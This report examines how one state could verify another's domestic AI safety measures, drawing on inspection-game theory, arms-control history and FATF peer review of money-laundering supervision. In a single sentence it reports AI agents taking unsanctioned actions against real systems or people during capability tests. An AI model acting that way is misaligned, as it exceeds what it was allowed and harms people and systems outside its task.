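# What Verification of a State's Domestic AI Safety Measures Would Require

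## What states promise about AI safety and what checking it involves

Verification is any process by which one party judges, from evidence, whether another is keeping an agreed rule. The best-known examples come from arms control. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how new methods for verifying missiles widened the range of possible agreements late in the Cold War and eventually led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The governments that signed that treaty owned the missiles, whereas a government that promises safe artificial intelligence is making a promise about the conduct of private companies, which it may or may not supervise. A foreign state that wants to check the promise has to find out what happens inside companies that have no obligation to answer its questions.

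States want to check each other's AI safety measures because a state that restrains its own developers may fall behind if others do not do the same. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observed that lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to be retreating from stricter proposals because of this risk.

### Models, training, compute and tests

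A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey from a Beijing-based organisation, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no size threshold, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves.

Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit a very large body of data. Every product built on the model inherits the abilities it gained in training, so safety promises often concern the developer as well as the businesses that later use the model.

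Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so legislators use training compute as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*), and California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 30,000 such chips would need about three months.

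In a capability test, an examiner gives the model tasks to find out whether it can do something dangerous, such as attacking a computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Rewording the tasks can change the results a good deal, and nobody can foresee every harmful use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that runs such tests, said in 2024 that the tests could not yet be used to certify a system as safe.

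### Three links between the promise and the developer

A state's promise affects a model only if a law requires the promised conduct, a regulator applies the law, and the developer obeys it.

States often publish AI policies that don't legally oblige anyone to do anything. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched the primary legal texts of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated. A government could therefore truthfully tell its treaty partners that it has a national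 strategy, a code of practice and a set of guidelines, even if none of them legally binds developers.

At the second link, the law exists but the regulator cannot or does not use it. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues found lacked the power to act on its own findings, and four in five of the institutions they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference survey, which scored 24 countries, is somewhat more encouraging. More than 40 percent had relatively stable arrangements for independent verification and compliance review, though only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and about a fifth for controlling risks and deployment. The two findings are compatible because a well-established review body may still lack the power to compel anyone. Both studies relied on public documents, which describe a regulator's powers but seldom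 how it has used them.

The third link depends on the company. The World Internet Conference points out that outsiders cannot easily tell from corporate statements alone whether a developer has put its safeguards fully in place. Baker and colleagues give some reason for doubt, citing press reports that leading developers fell short of commitments to invest in safety, rushed products out or suppressed whistleblowers. A company can also avoid a rule without breaking it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI models already in use, warns that a determined company can move the running of its model to another country, and treats this as the main limit of domestic regulation. Once the model runs abroad, the regulator has little or no authority over it.

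### What states have promised so far

Most international promises on AI safety are political declarations. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU, recognised the risks of frontier AI and called for cooperation, but created no procedure for checking what any signatory did at home. Later initiatives have mostly added forums for discussion and study. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel published a preliminary report on AI, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. The organisation's purposes include safe AI development, but it is unclear whether it will ever examine its members' domestic measures. Government testing institutes from several countries have also run joint tests of AI systems, which help the institutes agree on methods but do not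 check whether any participating country enforces its rules. In mid-2026, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identified only one concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China, a 2024 affirmation of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the only one of these promises that takes the form of a binding treaty. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU.) As of December 2026 the convention has not entered into force. According to the Council of Europe, that requires five ratifications, at least three of them by its member states, followed by a three-month wait. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial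 Intelligence* showed 21 signatures on 23 October 2026, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the next day, the convention would not have entered into force until February 2027.

Once in force, the Council of Europe convention will give other states some means of checking, because it provides for a Conference of the Parties and requires each party to report. Each party must also address the risks that private companies create, but it declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. Two states could therefore both comply while holding their developers to quite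 different standards, so a verifier would have to judge each state against its own declaration.

The EU's declaration names the AI Act as its way of applying the convention to private actors. The EU is thus using a domestic law as evidence that it is keeping an international promise, and other governments could do the same with their own laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and China has issued separate rules for generative services, for the labelling of AI-made content and for AI agents. Such laws give powers to the state's own regulator but not to foreign governments. They also rely on what developers report about themselves. According to a policy brief in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) materials, this self-reporting does not remove the need for external oversight in the EU, the United States or China.

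### Direct and indirect verification

A foreign state can check another state's AI safety measures directly or through that state's regulator. In what Harack and colleagues call direct verification, a state or a central international institution itself examines the detailed behaviour of another state. Verification by an international inspectorate counts as direct if its staff have immediate access to the people, equipment and activities concerned. In indirect verification, the verifier relies on a domestic institution for the facts about companies.

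In one form of indirect verification, an international organisation certifies whether, and how completely, a state has written agreed standards into its law, much as existing bodies do in civil aviation and shipping. In another, states send groups of experts to inspect one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules against money laundering.

Verifiers will tend to prefer the direct method because it gives them more reliable information. The state under review will tend to prefer the indirect one because it keeps the state's most valuable secrets with its own regulator. Harack and colleagues take no side, but their feasibility estimates bear on the question. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Until then, much of what a verifier learns about companies will have to come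 through the domestic regulator, and it will omit anything the regulator has missed.

This division of labour can also be defended on grounds other than necessity. *Beyond Training* argues that domestic regulators have a comparative advantage in enforcement and multilateral bodies have one in verification. A regulator can fine a company or search its offices, but it cannot vouch for its own diligence to a suspicious foreign government.

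### From a vague promise to a checkable claim

No verifier can check a promise that AI "will be developed safely" until someone settles which models it covers, who must do what to them, by when, and what record that will leave. Turning general promises into such specific terms is a main subject of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. Dong's commentary from Tsinghua University, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, describes records such as tamper-evident logs of which model ran and what it did, and tests that a third party can repeat.

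An imaginary State A promises that an independent body will test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangerous capabilities before release, and that developers will report serious incidents within 15 days. Whether State A has kept each part of this promise is, in principle, a yes-or-no question. A real State A would most likely be the United States or China, because according to published estimates, no developer based in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped had trained a model above that threshold by the end of July 2026.

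The number of operations is a precise measure, but it is only a stand-in for danger, chosen because people can count it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) openly uses the same stand-in, on the ground that the science of AI safety is too immature to base a rule on the danger itself. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so over time a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models that have that capability. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that states may verify compliance with a technical rule perfectly and still not achieve the rule's purpose. State A's promise has this kind of gap because it requires a test but doesn't specify what happens if the model does badly.

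The wording is also open to dispute. Researchers disagree on whether a count of training compute should cover only the first large training run or also the later work that refines the model. The term "serious incident" is unclear too. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems or people during capability tests. A developer in State A might argue that such an event does not trigger the 15-day deadline because it happened during testing, before release.

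To believe State A, a verifier would need the following facts.

| Link | Fact the verifier needs | How a breach could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A binding text places both duties on every developer in State A | The duties appear only in guidance, or an exemption covers the largest developer |
| Law | The text defines operations, release, independence and serious incident | A developer uses a model internally for months and says it has released nothing |
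| Regulator | The regulator can demand records and has staff who understand them | It files what companies send and checks none of it |
| Regulator | It has used its powers when a developer fell short | Penalties exist in law and no company has ever paid one |
| Developer | The list of models above 10^26 operations is accurate | A developer understates a training run to stay below the line |
| Developer | No undeclared facility has trained another such model | The model appears in no record that the verifier receives |
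| Developer | An independent body tested each model before release, in the version that reached users | The company changes the model after the test, or the tester depends on it for income |
| Developer | Every serious incident reached the regulator within 15 days | A company that conceals incidents files the same empty report as one that had none |

A verifier can establish the first two facts largely by reading. The next two require access to the regulator's files and interviews with its staff. State A might well allow both, since neither has to expose a company's secrets. An indirect verifier would concentrate on the first four rows and take the regulator's word for the rest, while a direct verifier would check the last four itself.

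Of those last four, the completeness of the record is harder to establish than its accuracy. Baker and colleagues write that the verifier must confirm both that the declared uses of compute follow the rules and that no undeclared uses exist. Ruling out undeclared uses means accounting for the work of every known data centre and checking that there are no hidden ones, including large collections of chips scattered over many sites. State A's regulator faces the same difficulty on its own territory, so a verifier that relies on it needs to know how the regulator would discover an unreported training run.

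## What theory says about when checking works

A verifier will sometimes miss an unreported training run, whether it relies on State A's regulator or sends its own inspectors. Its checks can still deter State A from cheating if they make State A expect to lose more than it gains. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious studies of what are now called inspection games.

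### The deterrence condition

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out the simplest version. A state that complies gets 0. A state that cheats gains G if nobody notices and loses L if the verifier catches it. If p is the chance that the verifier catches it, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Complying is the better choice when this amount is below zero, which means that p × L must be larger than (1 − p) × G. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (G + L) > G, and so

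p > G / (G + L).

Suppose the gain G is 10 and the penalty L is 5, in the same unit. The verifier then needs a chance of detection above 10/15, or about 67 percent. If the gain falls to 1 and the penalty stays at 5, about 17 percent is enough. Only the ratio of gain to penalty matters, so a verifier that cannot improve its detection can ask for a heavier penalty instead.

The gain from cheating may be large with AI. A government that expects the leading developer to bring it lasting economic or military power will estimate a high G, which raises the required chance of detection. Harack and colleagues point to a similar pattern in older treaties. The great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention was delayed for decades until its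 verification problem was solved. The temptation also varies within a single promise. A developer in State A that reports an incident on day 20 instead of day 15 gains very little, while one that hides a whole model from the independent tester may gain months on its rivals. A verifier could reasonably accept a modest chance of catching late reports and spend most of its effort on finding hidden models.

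The p in the formula is the chance of catching a cheat who is trying to hide. Avenhaus's example is ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where the condition reduces to checking a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. Munich's actual figures came close to that. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, which Avenhaus attributes partly to habitual fare dodgers often recognising the inspectors before they can check tickets. A government can presumably watch its inspectors at least as well, so a detection rate averaged over all companies will overstate p.

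Deterrence also depends on whether detected breaches are punished. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington has typically been reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wanted to protect the negotiating process. Suppose that treaty partners punish only one in five detected breaches, and that a state that goes unpunished keeps its gain. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 17 percent, if every detected breach is punished, to 83 percent. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is still 5, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

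Detection can also come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a critical time to the model, which is the longest delay before detection that still serves the agreement's purpose. For State A's testing rule that time is short, since a verifier that learns of a missing test a year after release can do little about the release. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the idea to a far more ambitious promise, in which two countries pause frontier development when one is six months behind the other. Because both keep adding chips during the pause, a secret restart would let the follower catch up with the leader in 12 months at the start, but in under 6 months two years later. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter a breach. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the gains from cooperating after 18.9 months. Halving the price of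 monitoring extends the deal to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the deal out from the start. The inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the dates deserve little weight. The mechanism is more general, and it implies that a fixed inspection schedule may deter less each year as computing power grows.

False alarms make cheating harder to deter in two ways. First, they harm innocent states, which makes compliance less attractive. If a false alarm lowers the accused state's payoff by 2 and happens 10 percent of the time, the threshold in the easier example rises from 17 to 20 percent. Second, they weaken the verifier's motive to check. A verifier that trusts State A expects only expense and possible embarrassment from an inspection, so it is tempted to skip it. State A foresees this and is tempted to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the verifier can avoid this problem by announcing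 its inspection policy in advance and credibly committing to it. A treaty could provide that commitment through a schedule of inspections that neither side can quietly drop.

### How separate checks combine

No single check on State A is likely to reach 67 percent. Harack and colleagues argue that all verification tools are imperfect, so verifiers often have to combine tools that cover each other's weaknesses. How much verifiers gain from combining them depends on where the evidence comes from.

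Suppose 1,000 states have all made State A's promise and 100 are secretly breaking it, so before any checking, a given state has a 10 percent chance of being in breach. The verifier runs three checks, which miss 60, 40 and 30 percent of violations. Each check also wrongly flags 10 percent of compliant states. These rates are invented. The table tracks the states that pass every check.

| Checks passed | States in breach | Compliant states | Chance that a state with a clean record is in breach |
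|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| First | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |
| First and second | 24 | 729 | 3.2% |
| All three | 7 | 656 | 1.1% |

The last two rows hold only if the checks are independent, meaning that the second check is as likely to catch a violation the first one missed as it is to catch any other. If the second and third checks only repeat the first, they rule out no more violators, and the chance of a breach stays at 6.9 percent however many clean reports arrive.

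Independence matters just as much for deterrence. Three independent checks catch about 93 percent of violators, more than the 67 percent needed for deterrence in the harder example. Three copies of the first check catch only 40 percent, so a state with that much to gain would cheat.

Three reports that draw on one company's data are therefore one piece of evidence. A developer in State A might tell the regulator that it has trained two models above the threshold. The regulator prints the number in its annual report, and the foreign ministry copies it into a report to the treaty partners. A verifier now has three official documents that all rest on the developer's own count. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats checking as a game because the inspected party may manipulate its data. Most real cases will fall between full independence and plain repetition. An auditor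 may collect some measurements itself and take the rest from the company, and a verifier would have to ask which conclusions depend on which measurements.

More checks also produce more false alarms. In the example, 27 percent of the compliant states fail at least one of three independent checks. The first check alone would flag 40 violators and 90 compliant states, so only 31 percent of its alarms would point to a real violation. An alarm like that is a good reason to check again but weak grounds for a penalty.

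### Proving that something is not happening

A clean result is weakest when the question is whether something exists at all. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Proving that it lacks the capability may take a large amount of evidence of several kinds. Similarly, a government can explain what a known team of researchers does, but can hardly show that no other team exists. It can produce its laws and enforcement record and still have great difficulty showing that it is not secretly working against those laws.

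The arithmetic from the previous example shows why. Suppose the verifier searches for undeclared facilities with a method that misses 90 percent of them and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there are none. An alarm is then equally likely whether or not a facility exists, so a clean result leaves the chance of a breach unchanged at 10 percent. A clean result is evidence of compliance only to the extent that the search would probably have found a facility if one existed.

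*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes how US intelligence misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. In 2002 the US intelligence community concluded that they were still running. It had almost no direct evidence, but this surprised no one because Iraq had concealed so much before. Once analysts assume that a state hides things nearly perfectly, finding nothing cannot change their minds.

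Harack and colleagues describe three partial remedies. The state under review can declare its sites and projects, which gives the verifier specific claims to test. The verifier can search separately for what the declarations leave out. Both can also keep accounts of a limited input, such as AI chips, because the more chips the verifier traces to permitted work, the fewer remain for hidden work. Secret chip production would undermine this last remedy.

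### The transparency-security trade-off

Opening everything to inspectors would make hidden activity easier to rule out, but a state may refuse for reasons other than hiding weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The remaining inspections could never reassure the outside world.

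Coe and Vaynman build a general theory on this problem. In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. Monitoring has to reveal enough that the first state would expect to be caught if it cheated, but so little that the second state would not prefer to exploit what it learns by attacking or by arming itself. These requirements set a minimum and a maximum level of openness. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

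In the model, the two states could always make a deal if openness did not harm their security, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would not have to be perfect. The model favors verification by treating inspections as free and leaving out false alarms, but even then the main obstacle is what else an inspector sees. Coe and Vaynman find the same obstacle between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. Limits on large warships succeeded in that period because spies could verify them from outside. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, which makes the cases important but does not show how often the trade-off was decisive elsewhere.

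The severity of the trade-off depends on what is being controlled and what surrounds it. Inspections must be more intrusive when the activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or similar to civilian work. They are more dangerous to the host when other secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which requires visits to a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could require visits to many military bases.

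Frontier AI has features of both. The largest training runs need big data centres, which private companies often own. But the same kinds of chips can train a prohibited model or serve ordinary customers, and the data centre may also hold trade secrets, customers' data or a military client's work. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that technologies with both civilian and military uses create a dilemma for states, which may want to limit military competition but do not want to give up valuable civilian uses. Harack and colleagues add that an inspection does little harm to security if foreign intelligence services already know whatever else it would reveal, and they hope that specialised hardware can one day confirm compliance while disclosing almost nothing else.

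By these criteria, the regulator's files are much easier to open to inspection than a data centre. A verifier that relies only on the files avoids much of the trade-off, but all of its evidence may come from the company.

### Why states break their promises

The deterrence condition describes a government that weighs whether to cheat and decides to do it. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that this seldom happens. They accept that states sometimes break treaties on purpose, but trace most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, or the time large social and economic changes take.

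Their argument about capacity fits AI closely. Any state can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, because only states conduct such tests. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide aims to change what power stations and drivers do, so the state has to pass laws, write detailed regulations and enforce them, and even rich states cannot be confident of success. Iraq's nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries presumably had the will and the means to control such exports. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report how much of the controlled chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries, and an expert group found that they generally lacked the technical knowledge to collect the data, so punishing them would not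 have produced it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that most states keep most treaties and that penalties are rare, but dispute the inference that penalties are unnecessary. States may mainly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, just as a school orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. The important measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would otherwise do. In their model of two countries with 100 percent tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

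Their best practical case is oil pollution from tankers. Between 1954 and 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. New rules then required separate ballast tanks and let ports detain any ship that lacked the required certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine, and compliance became almost perfect. The case only partly distinguishes between the two theories, because a ballast tank is also much easier to check than a discharge in mid-ocean. Depth is also hard to measure. Downs and colleagues concede that several arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, but reply that the collapse of the Soviet system may make those cuts look deeper than they were. Researchers have since used statistics, mainly on human rights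 treaties, to test such claims.

A verifier in State A would ask different questions depending on which side they followed. One who follows Chayes and Chayes would start with the wording of the law, then ask whether the regulator has the staff, money and technical skill to apply it, and whether it has improved since the last visit. This verifier would respond to a missing incident report by offering training. One who follows Downs and colleagues would ask who profited from the missing report, whether the fine exceeds what the developer gained by not reporting, and whether the promise changed developers' behavior. If every developer in State A already commissioned independent tests before the law required them, perfect compliance would be weak evidence of how State A would behave under a more demanding rule.

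The pattern of failures can help distinguish the two explanations. A regulator that lacks capacity should fail with small and large developers alike, and should improve when it gets help. One that protects a national advantage should fail mostly where the stakes are highest. But a government can also deliberately keep its regulator weak by giving it too few staff to notice violations. To detect that, a verifier would need to see both the budget the regulator requested and the budget it received.

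## Peer review: the evidence from FATF mutual evaluations

Governments already have a method for checking whether another state's regulator does its job, which they developed to fight money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It has 40 members, 38 of them countries or territories, and nine regional bodies apply the same standards to most of the rest of the world.

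Criminal money moves through private banks, law firms and estate agencies, so a government that promises to stop it is promising to control what companies do, much as State A is. The FATF sends experts from other states to judge whether the government supervises these companies properly, rather than auditing the companies itself. It calls this form of peer review a mutual evaluation.

### How an evaluation proceeds

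An evaluation takes up to 18 months, according to *Mutual Evaluations*, FATF's outline of the procedure. An evaluation of Canada ended with a report published on 29 September 2026.

Before an evaluation begins, the FATF trains national experts, and its President picks a team from among them. The state under review has no say in the choice. Under FATF's (2022) rules for the current round, a team usually has five or six members, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. Team members sign confidentiality agreements and declare any conflict of interest.

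The state then describes its laws, regulations and institutions. The assessors spend about four months comparing this self-assessment with the FATF's 40 Recommendations, and draft a rating for each. They then decide where to look hardest during their visit, a step called scoping, given the country's risks, its type of economy and the maturity of its controls. Canada's criminal money, for example, comes mainly from drug trafficking, fraud, commercial trade fraud and tax crimes, according to Reuters' *Canada should strengthen prosecution of sophisticated financial crime, global watchdog says* (2026). Drug traffickers there often put their profits into real estate.

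FATF assessors visited Canada for three weeks in November 2025. Over the whole review, they dealt with more than 700 people from ministries, police forces, supervisors, banks and other businesses (Bronskill, 2026, *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases*). A host state must give assessors the documents they need, redacted where necessary, and keep listening devices out of the room where they deliberate.

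After the visit, the assessors write a draft. The state can comment on it and argue its case in person, and reviewers from other countries check that the ratings are consistent with earlier ones, but the assessors alone decide what to propose. The draft then goes to the plenary, the meeting of all members, which discussed Canada in June 2026. The plenary can overrule the assessors only by a consensus of every member except the state under review. A state therefore cannot get a better rating through lobbying if even one other member objects, though a single ally can also preserve an overly generous rating by blocking a downgrade.

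Publication followed after a last quality check, ten months after the visit. Canada now has three years to complete a set of priority reforms.

Throughout the process, the state has to demonstrate to the FATF that it complies. If it misses its deadlines, the assessors may finish the report with whatever information they have. Doubtful cases therefore count against the state, which gives every government a reason to keep good records of what its regulators do. But this rule does not enable assessors to discover what a state has hidden, or to distinguish a regulator that does nothing from one that works hard but documents its work badly.

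### What changed in the fifth round

The FATF adopted the first two reports of its fifth round of evaluations, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF 2025). It now aims to evaluate each member every six years instead of roughly every ten. Its plenary meets three times a year and normally discusses two or three reports each time, so it can review 38 members in about four to six years, with little room for extra visits. The 2022 rules were less strict and set only an ideal gap of five to eleven years since the last evaluation.

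Each country also receives a roadmap of "key recommended actions" to complete, normally within three years. In earlier rounds, a state could make steady progress on minor points and leave its worst weakness for later. The roadmap makes that harder because the follow-up concentrates on the listed actions. FATF (2026) says the new evaluations emphasize results more than earlier ones did.

### Laws and results

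An evaluation produces two sets of scores. Technical compliance measures whether the laws and institutions required by each of the 40 Recommendations exist and are in force. For each Recommendation, a country is rated compliant if it has no shortcomings, largely compliant if they are minor, partially compliant if they are moderate and non-compliant if they are major. Effectiveness measures how far the system achieves eleven goals, called immediate outcomes. One of them is that the authorities investigate money laundering and punish offenders. Effectiveness on each goal is rated high if only minor improvements are needed, substantial if moderate ones are needed, moderate if major ones are needed and low if fundamental ones are needed.

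A verifier who checked only Canada's laws would have missed two weaknesses in how they work in practice. FATF's *Canada* gives the country good ratings on 36 of 40 legal standards (16 compliant and 20 largely compliant), with the other 4 rated partially compliant. On results, only 6 of 11 ratings were good (substantial), and the other five were moderate. Canada's law against money laundering got the top rating, but its investigation and prosecution of the crime were rated only moderate. Its financial supervisors have all the powers they need, yet supervision of banks and of other businesses was only moderately effective.

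Results can also be better than the laws suggest. The FATF published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the country did well on only 30 of the 40 Recommendations, six fewer than Canada, but on 9 of the 11 outcomes, three more than Canada. Experienced investigators can apparently achieve a good deal with incomplete laws.

Countries usually do better on technical compliance than on effectiveness. The FATF's own *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) put technical compliance at 76 percent, up from 36 percent in 2012, but effectiveness at only 21 percent, as CoinGeek reported. The two are scored on different scales, so the difference between 76 and 21 has no exact meaning. Still, the result is credible, partly because it embarrassed the FATF. Over ten years of peer review,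 legislation improved greatly, but most countries still could not show that it worked.

This is the main evidence for the complaint that the FATF encourages box-ticking. A government can copy a model law in a few months without annoying anyone powerful, but prosecuting a well-connected banker is slower and politically harder. The FATF first concentrated on laws, found that they were not enough, and then made effectiveness the main part of the evaluation and the focus of the visit.

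### The grey list and the black list

The FATF can put a country on a public list but cannot fine it. The grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", names countries with strategic deficiencies that have agreed to fix them by a deadline. The FATF's plan for Bolivia, for example, includes supervising estate agents and lawyers according to risk, and increasing investigations and prosecutions of money laundering. Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026) counted 22 countries on the list after the June meeting. The FATF removed four in October, leaving 18.

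The black list contains North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to require extra checks on business with all three, and to take countermeasures against the first two. The countermeasures against North Korea include closing the accounts its banks use to make payments abroad.

Grey-listing formally requires much less of other countries. *International cooperation*, from Finland's financial supervisor FIN-FSA, explains that the FATF does not require extra checks on grey-listed countries and warns banks against cutting off whole classes of customers. But the FATF encourages its members to consider the list when assessing risks, and national authorities pass this on. In October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, told American institutions to consider the latest lists when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries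 From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

A bank that handles criminal money risks a penalty. Canada's TD Bank, for instance, paid the largest fine ever to settle an American money laundering case. A bank loses little by comparison when it leaves a small foreign market, so many banks do more than the FATF asks. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this unofficial market enforcement in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021). She traces how foreign banks reduce lending and services to the listed country, the country's own banks lose business, and those banks then press their government for the reforms the FATF wants.

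Once a country is on the list, thousands of banks respond for their own reasons. This appeals to a verifier because no foreign government has to decide to punish the country.

### How much listing achieves

Morse tested the effect of listing on legislation in her 2019 article *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. She compared how soon listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the form that the FATF requires. Listed countries did so sooner, and the effect was stronger in countries more closely tied to international markets, which suggests that shame alone did not move governments. But the FATF does not choose countries at random, and a government already under pressure to reform may both be listed and change its law quickly. The study also measured how soon states passed laws, which is the part of compliance they find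 easiest.

Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated what listing costs in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund paper. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and a machine-learning method that selects which other influences on capital flows to control for. Grey-listing went with a fall in capital inflows of 7.6 percent of GDP on average. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0 percent of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9 percent and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6 percent. (They estimated each effect separately, so the parts do not add up to the total.)

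A loss of that size would outweigh most of what a small economy could gain from lax supervision. The estimate may be too high, though, because countries often enter the list during political or economic trouble that also drives investors away, and statistical controls may not remove all of that effect. The estimate also covers no rich country and doesn't indicate how much investment the United States or China would lose.

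### What the ratings miss and whom the lists hurt

None of the eleven outcomes measures how much crime a system prevents, a number nobody could supply. Canada's government estimates that between 45 and 113 billion Canadian dollars are laundered there each year, so laundering could fall by half without anyone being sure of it. Assessors therefore judge effectiveness from what the authorities do, such as how many cases they prosecute and how many assets they seize. A government can raise those figures by pursuing easy cases, but assessors also compare the cases with the country's risks. They criticised Canada, for example, for rarely prosecuting professional launderers, not for having too few cases overall.

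Critics also accuse the FATF of treating powerful states gently. The evidence from its evaluation of the United States is mixed. The assessors rated the country low on supervision of lawyers, accountants, estate agents and other non-financial businesses, and on transparency about who really owns companies, on which it had also scored low in 2016. American rules that took effect in 2024 would have required about 32 million companies to report their owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies, which left an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year to report. The assessors found no clear risk-based justification for the exemption.

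Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes how the Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026, after the assessors had left. The Treasury cites privacy and security as reasons for also deleting information about Americans that companies had already filed, which would leave less evidence for any later evaluation. The FATF placed the United States in "enhanced follow-up", the stricter of its two forms of follow-up reporting, but did not put it on the grey list.

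The assessors were willing to give a powerful state the lowest rating, but it is harder to say whether the consequences were equally impartial. A country that does well on nine of eleven outcomes can argue strongly that its system is not deficient as a whole. Wealth alone does not keep a country off the grey list, though the two wealthy countries listed recently, Kuwait and Monaco, are both small. Kuwait joined in February 2026. Monaco was on the list from June 2024 until October 2026 and had substantially completed its action plan before it left, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). The mixed American result could also be presented in different ways. The Treasury's press release led with the FATF's recognition of how effective the American system was, while PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) led with the weaknesses.

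Poorer countries carry much of the burden. Of the ten that the FATF removed from the grey list at its meetings in October 2025, June 2026 and October 2026, eight are African. An evaluation also tests a government's administrative capacity, because the host has to translate documents, provide interpreters and assemble evidence for every outcome. *Lessons Learned from the Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations*, a brief by Chase and Reiser for the British think tank RUSI, considers whether such practical problems distort the results. Since 2024 the FATF has normally exempted the UN's least developed countries from the review that leads to listing, unless it sees a significant risk.

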